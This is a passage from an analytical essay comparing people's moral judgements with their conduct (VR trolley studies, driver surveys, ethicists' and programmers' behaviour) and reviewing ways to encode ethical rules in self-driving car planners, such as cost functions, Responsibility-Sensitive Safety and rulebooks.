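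That failure is less surprising than it sounds, because someone can sensibly refuse to kill a person and still be willing to shock a mouse. The comparison between real and imaginary mice is fairer, and it suggests that people are more willing to reduce the total harm when the mice are real, but it doesn't show that they become utilitarians. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* criticises classifying "do something" as the utilitarian answer and "do nothing" as the deontological one. A participant who does nothing may think it wrong to shock the single mouse, or may just be unable to decide.

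Participants in the experiment with the stranger behaved worse, by most people's standards, than the written answers suggested. Those in the quiz and the mouse experiment did more to limit total harm, which a utilitarian would count as behaving better. The gap between judgement and conduct therefore does not always mean that people fall short of their ideals.

### Pushing a man off a virtual bridge

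Psychologists can't test the trolley problem by putting real people in danger, so *Virtual Morality* (Francis, Howard and colleagues, 2016) simulated the footbridge version. Participants wore a virtual-reality headset and stood behind a large man on a bridge while a trolley approached five people on the track. A voice told them they could push the man to derail the trolley, but that the choice was theirs. They had ten seconds to push him with a joystick. Other participants read about the same case, mixed in with nine other dilemmas.

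| Participants | Readers who called pushing acceptable | Readers who said they would push | People who pushed in virtual reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 students | 20% | 10% | 70% |
| 60 members of the public | 10% | 10% | 63.3% |

Each group contained only 20 or 30 people, but chance is unlikely to produce gaps this wide twice. In the second study, the people who went into virtual reality happened to score higher on a questionnaire about psychopathic traits, but those scores didn't predict who pushed. The joystick doesn't seem to be responsible either, because 40 more people answered written dilemmas with a joystick or a keyboard, and the device made no difference.

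It is debatable whether pushing a virtual man counts as real behaviour, since nobody dies. Participants may only have been answering a hypothetical question with pictures and shouting added. The experiment with the stranger showed how much people's answers can change when a question includes more detail, even when nothing is at stake.

*Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* (Pucci and Gagliardi, 2025) reviews 29 papers and finds that people generally sacrifice one person to save several more often in virtual reality than on paper, but the size of the difference varies a lot. In one footbridge study, 43 per cent of participants pushed the person in virtual reality and 31 per cent said in writing that they would. In another, the figures for sober participants were 75 and 25 per cent. A 2014 study by Patil and others is especially useful because the same 40 people answered both versions of several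 dilemmas. They sacrificed the few to save the many 95 per cent of the time in virtual reality and 76 per cent of the time in writing. Order mattered here too, as the difference was larger among those who did the written version first.

Simulations are probably least reliable for predicting self-sacrifice. In a simulated driving study with 189 participants, about 70 per cent were willing to die to save five to seven pedestrians. But they were in no danger, and people in the experiment about sparing a stranger pain were also generous when the money they gave up was imaginary.

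More convincing simulations would help, but the philosophers Ramirez and La Barge argue that if it would be wrong to put people through an experience in reality, it is also wrong to do so in a simulation that feels real. If they are right, a virtual footbridge dilemma realistic enough to reveal how people would act would be wrong to use. Pucci and Gagliardi also complain that equipment and scenarios differ so much between studies that results are hard to compare, and that few researchers have checked whether participants were trying to look good.

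### Choosing what to hit

The gap between what people say and what they do may be smaller in traffic dilemmas than in the footbridge dilemma. According to Pucci and Gagliardi, Leon Sütfeld and others gave people traffic dilemmas in text and in virtual reality in 2019, and found only minimal differences between the choices made in the two formats.

Two years earlier, Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2017), in *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, tried to model such choices mathematically. They put 105 people, mostly university students or visitors to a philosophy conference, in the driver's seat of a virtual car on a two-lane suburban road. Fog hid the road ahead until two obstacles appeared, one in each lane. Participants could change lanes with the arrow keys but couldn't brake, and the picture froze just before impact.

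The 17 obstacles included objects, animals, people and groups. An empty lane was an eighteenth option, which made 153 possible pairs. Each participant drove nine runs with four seconds to choose and nine with one second. The researchers excluded four people, which left 909 choices under each time limit. Three of the four had chosen the opposite of what the model predicted more than half the time. Excluding them makes the model look slightly better than it is, and may have removed people who sincerely disagreed with the rest.

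The researchers compared three models. Each calculates a score, X, and turns it into the probability that the driver takes the left lane, using the same formula as the model of kidney choices. At a score of 0 the driver is equally likely to take either lane, and a higher score makes the left lane more likely.

The pairing model has a separate number for each of the 153 pairs. The obstacle model has one number for each obstacle, which the researchers call its value of life:

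X = value of the obstacle on the right − value of the obstacle on the left

For example, when drivers had four seconds to choose, the boy's value was 2.76 and the man's was 2.12. If the boy is on the right and the man on the left, X is 0.64, so the model predicts a 65.5 per cent chance that the driver will go left and hit the man. The cluster model is cruder and uses one value for each of five categories: empty lane, objects, animals, humans and groups. All three models also adjust for the car's starting lane and any general preference for one side.

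To test each model, the researchers repeatedly fitted it to nine tenths of the choices and had it predict the rest:

| Model | Numbers to estimate | Correct predictions, four seconds | Correct predictions, one second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairing | 155 | 89.3% | 78.8% |
| Obstacle | 20 | 91.6% | 80.8% |
| Cluster | 7 | 91.2% | 80.5% |

A model with one value per obstacle predicted people's choices better than the pairing model did. The pairing model can represent more complicated preferences, but it was fitted to only about six choices per pair, so it also fitted random variation. At four seconds, for example, it ranked the goat above the boar, the boar above the deer, and the deer above the goat, a cycle that the simpler model can't represent.

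This is evidence against the idea that people's moral choices are too chaotic to model. It's weaker than the 91.6 per cent figure makes it look, because many of the pairs were easy, such as an object and a child. The cluster model, which treats all single humans alike, did almost as well as the obstacle model, so the experiment doesn't show that drivers' choices depended on age or sex. At four seconds, the man and the woman were paired only five times, and drivers hit the man in four of them, although the obstacle model put the probability of hitting him at 42 per cent.

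Sütfeld and colleagues also pooled everyone's choices, so their models, like the Moral Machine's country averages, can't distinguish disagreement from instability.

### One second to choose

When people had one second to choose instead of four, the models correctly predicted about 11 percentage points fewer of their choices, and the range of the obstacles' values halved. The researchers estimated how often people pressed the wrong key by looking at runs in which one lane was empty. Drivers hit the only obstacle in 2.8 per cent of those runs when they had four seconds and in 12 per cent when they had one.

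A rough calculation suggests that such slips explain most of the loss. Suppose they were equally common in all the other runs. At four seconds, the obstacle model must then have matched about 94.1 per cent of the choices people meant to make. If 12 per cent of choices are slips, the model will be right when it predicts the intended choice and there is no slip, or when it gets the intention wrong and a slip happens to produce the choice it predicted:

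(0.941 × 0.88) + (0.059 × 0.12) ≈ 0.835

So slips alone would reduce its accuracy from 91.6 to about 83.5 per cent. That drop is three quarters of the observed fall. Sütfeld and colleagues acknowledge that errors might explain all of the lost consistency.

They still take the result as a reason to let algorithms decide. Drivers in a real emergency usually have much less than a second to decide and aren't expecting the emergency, so they would presumably do worse. A program can compare the options in milliseconds and follow rules that people have debated and passed into law beforehand.

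The argument is stronger if the drivers' failures were slips. A driver who hits something when the other lane is empty has failed by her own standards and everybody else's. Pucci and Gagliardi describe a simulator study by Samuel and others in which drivers had two seconds to react in poor visibility. Some of them could have steered past five pedestrians without hitting anybody, but only 62.5 per cent of these did. A car that reliably took the empty lane would be an improvement under any moral theory.

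The human inconsistency in this experiment is a good reason to let a moral algorithm carry out a decision in an emergency. But the experiment doesn't settle what that decision should be, and consistency isn't enough to make it a good one, because a car that always hit the child would be perfectly consistent.

### Whether cars should learn from these choices

Sütfeld and colleagues argued that a car's ethical system should be based on human decisions made in the same context, because moral intuitions depend so much on context. Keeling (2017) raised two objections in a commentary of the same title.

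The first concerns their statement that there is "no ground truth in our ethical intuitions" that holds in every context. Geoff Keeling reads this as particularism. He accepts that people's intuitions vary, but says it takes a further argument to show that what is right varies in the way particularists claim. Some of the intuitions may be mistaken.

In *Response*, Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2018) reply that their argument doesn't depend on particularism. They claim only that researchers who want to know people's intuitions about a situation should reproduce that situation as closely as possible. This is a good answer, and the experiment with the stranger supports it. But it defends only a way of measuring intuitions, and their original claim was also about how to program cars.

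Keeling's second objection is to that claim. If Sütfeld and colleagues infer how cars should behave directly from how people behave, they face the problem of deriving an "ought" from an "is". If they think human snap decisions determine what is right, they need to explain why. We can expect more careful moral thought from engineers than from a driver who is about to crash, because engineers aren't under that pressure. Keeling would have them start from one of the best moral theories, such as utilitarianism or contractualism, which asks what principles people could justify to one another. He would do this even if the car would later refine its morals by machine learning, just as engineers might base its other reasoning initially on the theory of expected utility rather than on human habits.

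Sütfeld and colleagues answer that the choices were far from arbitrary, because people agreed strongly when they had four seconds to decide, and the results at one second were broadly similar. This shows people weren't guessing, but they could still have shared a prejudice. The answer is also hard to reconcile with the 2017 paper, which concluded that people are ill-equipped to make moral decisions quickly.

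Their better reply is that they never meant cars to copy people without reflection. An engineer can read the numbers in the model and change them. If the law forbids a car to consider age, for instance, she can give the boy and the man the same value so that neither is favoured. They add that philosophers haven't agreed on which theory is best, and that utilitarianism has no objective measure of harm. Measured choices could supply initial numbers where a theory gives only a direction, or draw attention to things that moral theories tend to leave out, such as animals.

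Keeling is right that the choices can't justify a rule by themselves. Sütfeld and colleagues effectively concede this in their reply, since engineers need something besides the data to decide which numbers to change. They are right, though, that a theory may not provide the numbers. Most theories imply that a person matters more than a dog, but that doesn't settle whether a car should accept a 5 per cent risk of injuring a person to avoid almost certainly killing a dog, an example from their 2017 paper.

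The experiment's values can't show how to weigh one risk against another, because every collision in it was certain. They measure how reliably participants chose to spare one obstacle over another, not how much worse it would be to hit one than the other. When participants were in a hurry, the values covered only half the range, even though the harm of hitting each obstacle was the same. An engineer who multiplied the values by the probability of a collision would be mistakenly treating them as a measure of harm.

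Pucci and Gagliardi describe four experiments by de Melo and others in which people decided whether their car should swerve into a wall, endangering the driver, or continue towards five pedestrians. People were more willing to swerve when the driver's risk of injury was low or the pedestrians' risk was high. They were also more willing when they believed that other people had chosen to swerve.

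## Studies of how drivers, ethicists and programmers behave

The argument from people's unethical conduct depends on the premise that neither the engineers who write a car's rules nor the public they serve acts ethically overall. "Overall" could mean that most people sometimes break moral rules, which is easy to believe, or that most people don't really accept those rules, which is a much stronger claim. Studies of how people drive, vote, answer email and do their jobs help to distinguish these claims.

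### What drivers admit

The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a research charity funded largely by North American motoring clubs, surveys US drivers every year. Zhang and Steinbach (2026), in *2025 Traffic Safety Culture Index*, report the answers of 2,699 licensed drivers from July and August 2025:

| Behaviour | Call it very or extremely dangerous | Say people important to them would disapprove | Did it in the past 30 days |
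|---|---|---|---|
| Driving 15 mph over the limit on a freeway | 48% | 83% | 48% |
| Driving 10 mph over the limit on a residential street | 61% | 90% | 37% |
| Running a red light when they could have stopped safely | 78% | 95% | 28% |
| Holding a phone and talking | 69% | 85% | 32% |
| Reading a text or email | 91% | 94% | 38% |
| Typing a text or email | 93% | 94% | 28% |

These group-wide percentages also give a minimum for how many drivers acted against their own judgement. Only 9 per cent of drivers don't consider it very dangerous to read a message at the wheel, but 38 per cent did it, so at least 29 per cent read one despite thinking it very dangerous. By the same reasoning, at least 20 per cent typed a message and at least 6 per cent ran a red light despite thinking it very dangerous.

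About 52 per cent of drivers don't think it very dangerous to drive 15 mph over a freeway limit, and 48 per cent did it. Possibly none of the drivers who did it thought it very dangerous. Much speeding may therefore reflect disagreement with the limit more than drivers acting against their own judgement.

Drivers can think something is dangerous without thinking it wrong, and drivers in the survey were asked about other people's disapproval, not their own. Support for a law is a better sign of what drivers accept, and 83 per cent support one against holding a phone and talking while driving. Since 32 per cent had recently done this, at least 15 per cent of drivers had recently done something they think the law should forbid.

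In an older edition of the survey, 73 per cent of drivers called running a red light completely unacceptable, and 36 per cent admitted to having done it in the past month (Claims Journal, 2015). For speeding on residential streets, the figures were 65 and 44 per cent. In both cases, therefore, at least 9 per cent of drivers had done something they found completely unacceptable.

Most of these lapses are occasional. In the 2025 survey, more than half of the drivers who ran a red light during the month did so only once, and only about 5 per cent of all drivers read messages "regularly" or "fairly often". Freeway speeding is more habitual, and 13 per cent of drivers do it at least fairly often. A driver who runs one red light but stops at dozens of others still mostly follows the rule.

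Weakness of will probably accounts for some of this, and vanity may too. About 78 per cent of drivers said they drive more safely than others, and 1 per cent said less safely. Those who rated themselves as more skilful were also more likely to speed on freeways, run red lights and tailgate or change lanes rapidly. Such a driver can sincerely support a speed limit as a rule for worse drivers. Drivers who thought risky behaviour was common in their neighbourhood were also more likely to report taking risks themselves. Perhaps they copy their neighbours, or perhaps people who speed like to think that everybody does.

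The true share of drivers who do what they disapprove of could be larger than these minimums if drivers hid what they did, as Zhang and Steinbach warn they may, or smaller if they exaggerated their disapproval to sound responsible.

### What roadside counters record

Speed counters measure drivers' behaviour without relying on drivers to report it accurately. According to the Department for Transport's *Vehicle speed compliance statistics for Great Britain*, 43 per cent of cars exceeded the limit on 30 mph roads in 2024, and 44 per cent did so on motorways. The figure was only 9 per cent on single carriageways with the national speed limit (60 mph for cars).

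The Department for Transport takes these measurements where nothing forces drivers to slow down, away from junctions, sharp bends, hills and speed cameras. It cautions that they don't estimate compliance across the whole road network, where traffic and bends would slow many drivers. The measurements better reflect how fast people drive when they can choose their speed.

These figures confirm that speeding is common among drivers who have the chance, and they make it hard to believe that a small group of reckless people is responsible. They aren't a direct check on the American answers, because the counters record any car above the limit as it passes, even one doing 31 mph, while the survey counts people who went well over the limit at least once in a month.

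Many of the same people presumably drive on all three kinds of road, so differences in temperament can't explain the low figure for single carriageways. Perhaps 60 mph is about as fast as most of them want to go on a two-way road. If so, the counters partly measure how well each limit matches drivers' wishes, and even full compliance wouldn't show that drivers were virtuous.

### Whether ethics professors behave better

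The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust spent years testing whether ethicists behave better. If studying ethics made people behave well, a company could hire ethicists to write its rules and worry less about everyone else's conduct. *The Behavior of Ethicists* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2014) reviews their work, which compared ethics professors with philosophers in other specialties and, for some measures, with professors outside philosophy.

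They checked library catalogues for missing philosophy books, state records for votes, and a conference's accounts for unpaid registration fees. At conferences, observers noted who talked during lectures, let the door slam or left cups behind. The researchers also sent professors emails that appeared to come from undergraduates and recorded who replied. In a survey of 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 other professors, they asked about both moral views and conduct. Some of the results were:

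| Measure | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called regularly eating the meat of mammals morally bad | 60% | 45% | 19% |
| Ate it at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |
| Said they gave at least 3% of their income to charity | 66% | 42% | 63% |
| Replied to the student emails | 62% | 59% | 58% |
| Votes per year | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The ethicists' views were stricter, but their behaviour was much the same. When Schwitzgebel and Rust combined 17 measures and gave each the same weight, ethicists broke the supposed norm 30.1 per cent of the time and other philosophers 31.0 per cent. One of the few clear differences went against the ethicists, since 8.5 per cent of borrowed ethics books were missing or more than a year overdue, compared with 5.7 per cent of other philosophy books. (The catalogues don't reveal who had them.)

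Some of the norms are debatable, and a professor who leaves a coffee cup behind has done little wrong. Schwitzgebel and Rust acknowledge that studying whether ethicists close doors quietly or return library books can't show whether they are kinder to their children or would be braver under a dictatorship.

In principle, all the ethicists who ate meat could have done so without hypocrisy, since 40 per cent of ethicists did not call eating it bad and 37 per cent had eaten it at their last evening meal. Schwitzgebel and Rust also measured the correlation between people's views and their own conduct, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Across all the issues, the correlation was 0.20 for ethicists, 0.24 for other philosophers and 0.16 for other professors, and the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

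A correlation of 0.20 is weak. Differences in people's moral views account for only about 4 per cent (0.20 squared) of the differences in what they do. The correlation is low partly because the measures are crude. One dinner, for example, is a poor guide to a person's diet. But even with better measures, it would be rash to infer a professor's beliefs from her behaviour, or the reverse.

Professors' reports of their own conduct can also be badly wrong. According to BioEdge, professors who claimed to answer at least 98 per cent of students' emails answered 64.3 per cent of the test emails. The few messages that may have gone into spam folders could hardly explain the whole difference.

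Until about 2018, all of this evidence came from one research group. Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner then repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries, comparing ethicists with other philosophers and with professors in other fields. They registered their plans in advance, and Schwitzgebel advised them. On the great majority of issues, the ethicists again reported behaving no better than the others.

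The ethicists' views were not consistently stricter than their colleagues' this time, and on some issues they were more lenient. Vegetarianism was the exception, as ethicists disapproved of eating meat more strongly and reported eating less of it. But the American and European samples differed more on meat than ethicists and their colleagues did, so where professors lived seems to have mattered more than their field.

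These results count against the view that moral expertise produces moral conduct. They are less of a problem for the Andersons' proposal, which relies only on ethicists' verdicts. A company that hires ethicists should value them for their arguments, but it has no reason to expect them to resist a bad instruction more firmly than anyone else.

### What programmers say they would do

Professional bodies have tried to improve programmers' decisions with codes of ethics. The best known in computing is that of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which intends it as a basis for ethical decisions. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested whether the code affected the decisions of 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers.

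Participants imagined joining a company as lead developer. The researchers told a randomly chosen half that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. They told the other half that the culture was based on the ACM code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. Everyone then read 11 short cases, such as a colleague's unreported problem or a question about collecting users' data, and chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

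The code made no statistically significant difference to how students or professionals responded to any of the 11 cases. This was still true after the researchers excluded the students who had barely looked at the code.

The study can't rule out a modest effect from the code of ethics. One case resembled Volkswagen's emissions scandal, in which software made diesel cars run cleanly only during official tests. Going by the published counts, 43 per cent of the professionals who saw the code would build such software, against 38 per cent of those who didn't. With about 50 people in each group, those figures are compatible with anything from a 13-percentage-point reduction due to the code to a 24-point increase. The comparison group had also heard that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment tested what the code adds to a general reminder.

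About 40 per cent of the professionals said they would build test-evading software, even though 100 of the 105 thought that ethical behaviour was probably or definitely important to an organisation's success. This is a reason for regulators not to take a company's safety tests on trust. The professionals were much more careful in another case that drew on the dispute over a Waymo engineer who took self-driving car code home. Only 11 would have downloaded the data to a personal drive, and 88 would have stayed late at the office to finish the work.

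None of the 19 students who recognised the Volkswagen story was willing to build the software, compared with 12 of the other 44. Perhaps programmers learn more from a real scandal than from a list of principles. The students who follow such news may also have been more scrupulous to begin with.

All these answers are intentions. McNamara and colleagues had hoped to learn about real decisions, but in early interviews people either couldn't remember any or seemed reluctant to discuss them. Someone might say she would refuse but give in when her manager is waiting, or say she would comply but balk when she sees what the software does.

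### What programmers can do about their concerns

IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) describes a survey of 421 developers by researchers in Oslo. Over half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, and 74 per cent said they would implement a feature that restricted "certain human freedoms or liberties", such as one that monitors citizens for security reasons.

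The question behind the 74 per cent figure is too broad to measure bad conduct. A device that stops a car from exceeding the speed limit restricts its driver's freedom, yet 72 per cent of American drivers want courts to be able to impose one on serious speeders. Regret is more informative, because people don't usually regret breaking a norm they don't hold.

Some programmers object but find they can't change anything. Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It's about power*, surveyed 115 software engineers about their ethical concerns at work and interviewed 21 of them. An engineer's success in raising a concern depended partly on how much of the company's business it called into question. One engineer noticed a fault in simulations of construction cranes after several serious crane accidents, and the company investigated and traced the fault to a data entry error. Another, at a payday lender,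 thought the whole business was wrong but saw no point in saying so, because he would in effect be asking the founders to close the company.

The same difference could arise with a car that passes cyclists too closely. If a faulty sensor reading makes the car pass at three feet instead of five, an engineer who reports the problem is helping the company do what it already wants. If managers chose three feet to shorten journeys, she is questioning a business decision and is less likely to succeed.

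Widder and colleagues report that money, immigration status, workplace culture and company incentives also limited what engineers could do. Their participants volunteered because they had concerns, so the study can't show how common such concerns are. *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), a survey of practitioners, gives a rough idea of how often engineers feel powerless. Of the 123 people who saw ethical issues in their software, about a quarter felt they could rarely or never intervene, though 61 per cent felt that their opinions on the issues were valued.

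Other programmers may not notice that they are making a moral decision. *The ethical agency of AI developers* (2023) draws on interviews with 40 developers, who had some authority to intervene in the systems they worked on but often didn't realise how many ethical decisions they made. An engineer who changes the weight given to a passenger's delay may think she is only adjusting comfort settings, and her private honesty won't help if nobody tells her that the change is also an ethical decision.

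### From private conduct to the code in the car

This evidence does not support the literal premise that people do not act ethically overall. Drivers, professors and programmers often break norms, including many they accept themselves. If people had no such norms, it would be hard to explain the minimums for phone use, the support for laws against it and the developers' regret. Speeding is the least clear case, because many drivers may sincerely think the limits are too low.

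The evidence also doesn't link programmers' private behaviour to the software their companies release. None of these studies compared how engineers drive with the code they write, or code from scrupulous teams with code from careless ones.

Review by several people can help even if each of them is unreliable. Suppose each of three engineers has a 40 per cent chance of going along with test-evading software, and any one of them can block it. If they decide independently, the chance that all three go along is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 6 per cent. If all three do what the same manager wants, the chance stays at 40 per cent.

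McNamara and colleagues recount that engineers at Volkswagen objected to management but didn't go to the authorities, and the company sold the cars. One estimate attributes 59 early deaths in the United States to the extra pollution. The engineers' objections achieved little without the power to block the decision, so the problem was apparently not, or not only, a lack of personal ethics among them.

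American drivers seem unwilling to trust companies to act responsibly on their own. In the 2025 survey by Zhang and Steinbach, about 90 per cent wanted developers of self-driving technology to be required to publish safety information and test results before their vehicles go on public roads, a larger share than wanted a law against holding a phone while driving.

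## Driving software with explicit moral rules

Regulators can inspect a car's moral rules only if engineers have written them down. But Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, saw "no obvious way to effectively encode complex human morals in software".

One of his examples is a car on a two-lane bridge when an oncoming bus veers into its lane. The car can drive off the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash, or hit the bus head-on, which he rates as moderate. It can also try to squeeze past on the right. It will then escape unharmed if the bus corrects its course, and crash severely if the bus doesn't. Goodall suggested scoring each choice by its possible outcomes:

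expected harm = (probability of outcome 1 × its severity) + (probability of outcome 2 × its severity) + …

Suppose a moderate crash scores 5, a severe one scores 8, and the bus has a 20 per cent chance of correcting. Squeezing past scores 0.8 × 8 = 6.4, which is worse than 5, so the car hits the bus head-on. If a severe crash scores 6 instead, squeezing past scores 4.8 and the car tries it. Goodall thought estimating the probabilities would be the hardest technical problem and choosing the severity scores the hardest moral one.

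He still thought engineers could start with existing technology by giving the car a few widely accepted rules, such as preferring property damage to injury and injury to death. The car would brake and evade when the rules conflicted or did not cover the situation. Later, a program would learn from people's judgements about crashes, within limits set by the written rules, and eventually cars would explain their decisions in ordinary language. He wanted written rules partly because a manufacturer could hide a bias towards its own passengers inside a neural network, and investigators might discover it only from long-term crash statistics.

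### Duties as limits, consequences as costs

Stanford engineers Chris Gerdes and Sarah Thornton proposed encoding duties as constraints in a planner and consequences as terms in its cost function. They developed the idea with two colleagues in *Incorporating Ethical Considerations into Automated Vehicle Control* (2017).

Under this scheme, engineers have to decide which considerations are constraints and which can be weighed against others. If the ban on crossing a double yellow line is a constraint, the car waits behind Goodall's fallen branch until somebody clears it. If crossing the line carries a penalty of 30 points and each second of delay adds 1, the car crosses after half a minute. Most people would probably be happy with that for the branch, but fewer would want the car to weigh a cyclist's five feet of room against delay in the same way.

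Constraints can also conflict and leave the planner with no path at all. Engineers often handle this by letting the planner break a constraint for a large penalty, say 1,000 points for each foot by which it passes a cyclist too closely. But the planner then weighs the constraint against other penalties, such as those for delay. If each second of delay adds 1 point, the car would pass a foot too close to save anything over 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. An engineer who thinks that no delay could justify the danger has to keep the constraint absolute and give the car a different fallback, such as stopping.

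### Traffic law as a program

Traffic law looks like an easier source of rules because it is already written down. In *Mind the Gaps*, Sartor, Wyner and Contissa (2025) programmed the UK Highway Code's rules about junctions in Logical English, a restricted form of English that a computer can translate into the logic programming language Prolog. Simulated cars query the rules to check whether they may enter a junction. The program can list in English the steps that led to its answer, and separate monitoring programs log possible violations for later legal analysis.

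The simulated world has only three roads and two junctions, and the researchers assume that the cars' sensors are always right. Even so, the wording of the code caused trouble. Rule 171 tells drivers to stop behind the line at a stop sign, which is easy to program, and then to wait for a safe gap in the traffic, which requires someone to define "safe". Many of the written rules rely on judgement in this way. Sartor and colleagues say that people know how to deal with phrases such as "take extra care" but that autonomous vehicles may not, so programmers may have to add common-sense rules of their own.

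### A formula for a safe distance

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), researchers at Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems, tried to replace some of that judgement with mathematics. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, they proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a precise interpretation of the legal duty to take reasonable care. They want a car never to cause a crash, to be able to compensate for other drivers' reasonable mistakes, and to drive nimbly enough not to block traffic. They don't promise that it will never crash, because a car hemmed in by traffic can't stop other cars from hitting it.

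*Naturalistic Driving Behavior*, from Arizona's Institute of Automated Mobility, whose members include Mobileye, lists the model's five rules in plain words. They include not hitting the car in front, not cutting in recklessly, and taking care where visibility is limited.

To avoid hitting the car in front, the rear car must keep enough distance to stop if the front car suddenly brakes. *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) gives the formula, which in simpler notation is:

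gap = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − w² / 2c

Here v is the rear car's speed and w is the front car's. The rear car takes ρ seconds to respond, and may accelerate at up to a before it does. (The 2020 paper describes a as the front car's acceleration, but the formula adds it to the rear car's speed.) The rear car then brakes at b or more, while the front car brakes at c or less. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it responds, the next is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance.

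Suppose both cars are doing 20 metres per second (72 km/h). The rear car responds in half a second and might accelerate at 2 m/s² in the meantime. It then brakes at 4 m/s² or harder, and the front car brakes at 8 m/s² at most:

(20 × 0.5) + (½ × 2 × 0.5²) + 21² / (2 × 4) − 20² / (2 × 8) = 10 + 0.25 + 55.125 − 25 ≈ 40.4 metres

At this speed, 40.4 metres is about two seconds of driving. The result depends heavily on the braking rates. The table keeps everything else the same and adds the number of five-metre cars that could pass along a lane each hour at the required gap:

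| Rear car brakes at least | Front car brakes at most | Required gap | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 40.4 m | 1,587 |
| 4 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 32.0 m | 1,944 |
| 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 22.0 m | 2,667 |
| 6 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 13.7 m | 3,857 |

If engineers assume that the front car never brakes harder than 6 m/s², the rear car can follow at 32 metres and the lane carries over a fifth more traffic. But if the front car then brakes at 8 m/s² and everything else goes as badly as the formula allows, the rear car hits it at about 29 km/h. Assuming 8 m/s² doesn't remove the danger, because a car that runs into a fallen load can stop faster than brakes could stop it. Whoever chooses the assumed braking limit is deciding which crashes are rare enough and mild enough for the car to ignore in exchange for more traffic or a quicker journey.

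Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye say that developers and regulators need to discuss the values, and Mobileye says that its vehicles' driving policy relies on "reasonable worst-case assumptions". What counts as reasonable is again a matter of judgement, but regulators can now argue about a number rather than the meaning of a phrase.

IAM planned to use recordings of ordinary American driving to find values for safety measures of this kind. Such recordings can show how hard people brake, which is an input to the formula, but not how much risk a car should be allowed to impose on the people behind and in front of it.

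*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) applies formal verification to RSS, which means proving mathematically that a model of a system always meets its specification. The proof covers one car following another, and two cars approaching head-on in the same lane, where both share responsibility for avoiding the collision. It holds for every case that fits its assumptions, which test driving could never establish. If the road is icy and the rear car can't brake at 4 m/s², the proof no longer applies.

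A more basic objection is that a car can avoid blame without behaving well. Goodall argued that a car should protect people even when they are at fault. Suppose a motorcyclist runs a red light, and the car could save him by scraping a parked van. The last of the model's five rules requires a car to avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another. Scraping the van would be another crash, so that rule doesn't require the car to save him, though many people would think a decent driver should.

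### Ranking the rules

Engineers at nuTonomy, a self-driving company owned by the car-parts maker Aptiv, took a different approach to conflicts between rules, ranking them by priority so that a lower rule gives way to a higher one. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) calls such a ranked set a rulebook. It says that nuTonomy used rulebooks on its cars, but that the paper's examples are simplified and don't reproduce the company's exact specification.

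Each rule gives a path a score of 0 if the path obeys it, and a higher score the more the path violates it. The degree of violation matters because a car may have to break a rule. If the speed-limit rule scored every violation as 1, a car that had to exceed the limit briefly would get the same score whether or not it slowed down again. Censi and colleagues suggest scoring the time spent above the limit instead, perhaps multiplied by the excess speed. For collisions with people, they suggest scoring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that can't avoid hitting someone still brakes as hard as it can.

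The planner compares two paths on the rules where they differ. It chooses a path that does worse on one rule only if that path does better on a higher-ranked rule. If avoiding collisions ranks above staying behind a double line, the car crosses the line to avoid an obstacle. The planner doesn't need weights that equate a collision with some number of line crossings.

The ranking doesn't have to be complete. In one of Censi and colleagues' examples, an obstacle partly blocks the lane, and each path either obeys a rule (0) or breaks it (1):

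| Path | Blocked | Leaves the lane | Too close to the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop behind it | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Squeeze past in the lane | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Move out and pass | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Move out further and pass | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the rule against being blocked ranks highest and the preference for a shorter path ranks lowest, with the clearance and lane-keeping rules between them and unranked against each other. Stopping is then the worst option, and moving out a little is better than moving out further because the path is shorter. But the rulebook doesn't determine whether the car should squeeze past or move out. The car moves out if somebody ranks clearance above lane-keeping, and squeezes past if they rank lane-keeping higher.

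The car behind the cyclist faces a similar choice, and the gap in the rulebook's ranking is useful because it lets engineers see that they still have a decision to make. A cost function with fixed weights produces a total for every path, so it would pick one of the two even if nobody had considered which was better. Ideally, Censi and colleagues would have national regulations set the priorities after public debate, and developers would settle whatever remains ambiguous.

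They also show how easily a ranking can include a contestable view. In another example, where the car must hit either an object in its own lane or an oncoming vehicle, they rank avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault above avoiding those that wouldn't, so the car stays in its lane. They say that this fully captures the idea behind RSS. But if that rule came first, the car would run over a child who had stepped into its lane rather than scrape an oncoming van. Engineers who foresaw this could prevent it by ranking a rule about harm to people above both.

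### How well the rankings match people's judgement

In *The Reasonable Crowd*, Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021) at Motional, which grew out of nuTonomy, tested a rulebook against the judgement of ordinary drivers. They simulated a car driving through each of 92 traffic scenarios in several ways, then showed 65 people pairs of videos and asked which car drove more reasonably. Participants had to have driven more than 20,000 miles in North America and passed a test with easy pairs. Together they gave 40,560 answers about 1,682 pairs.

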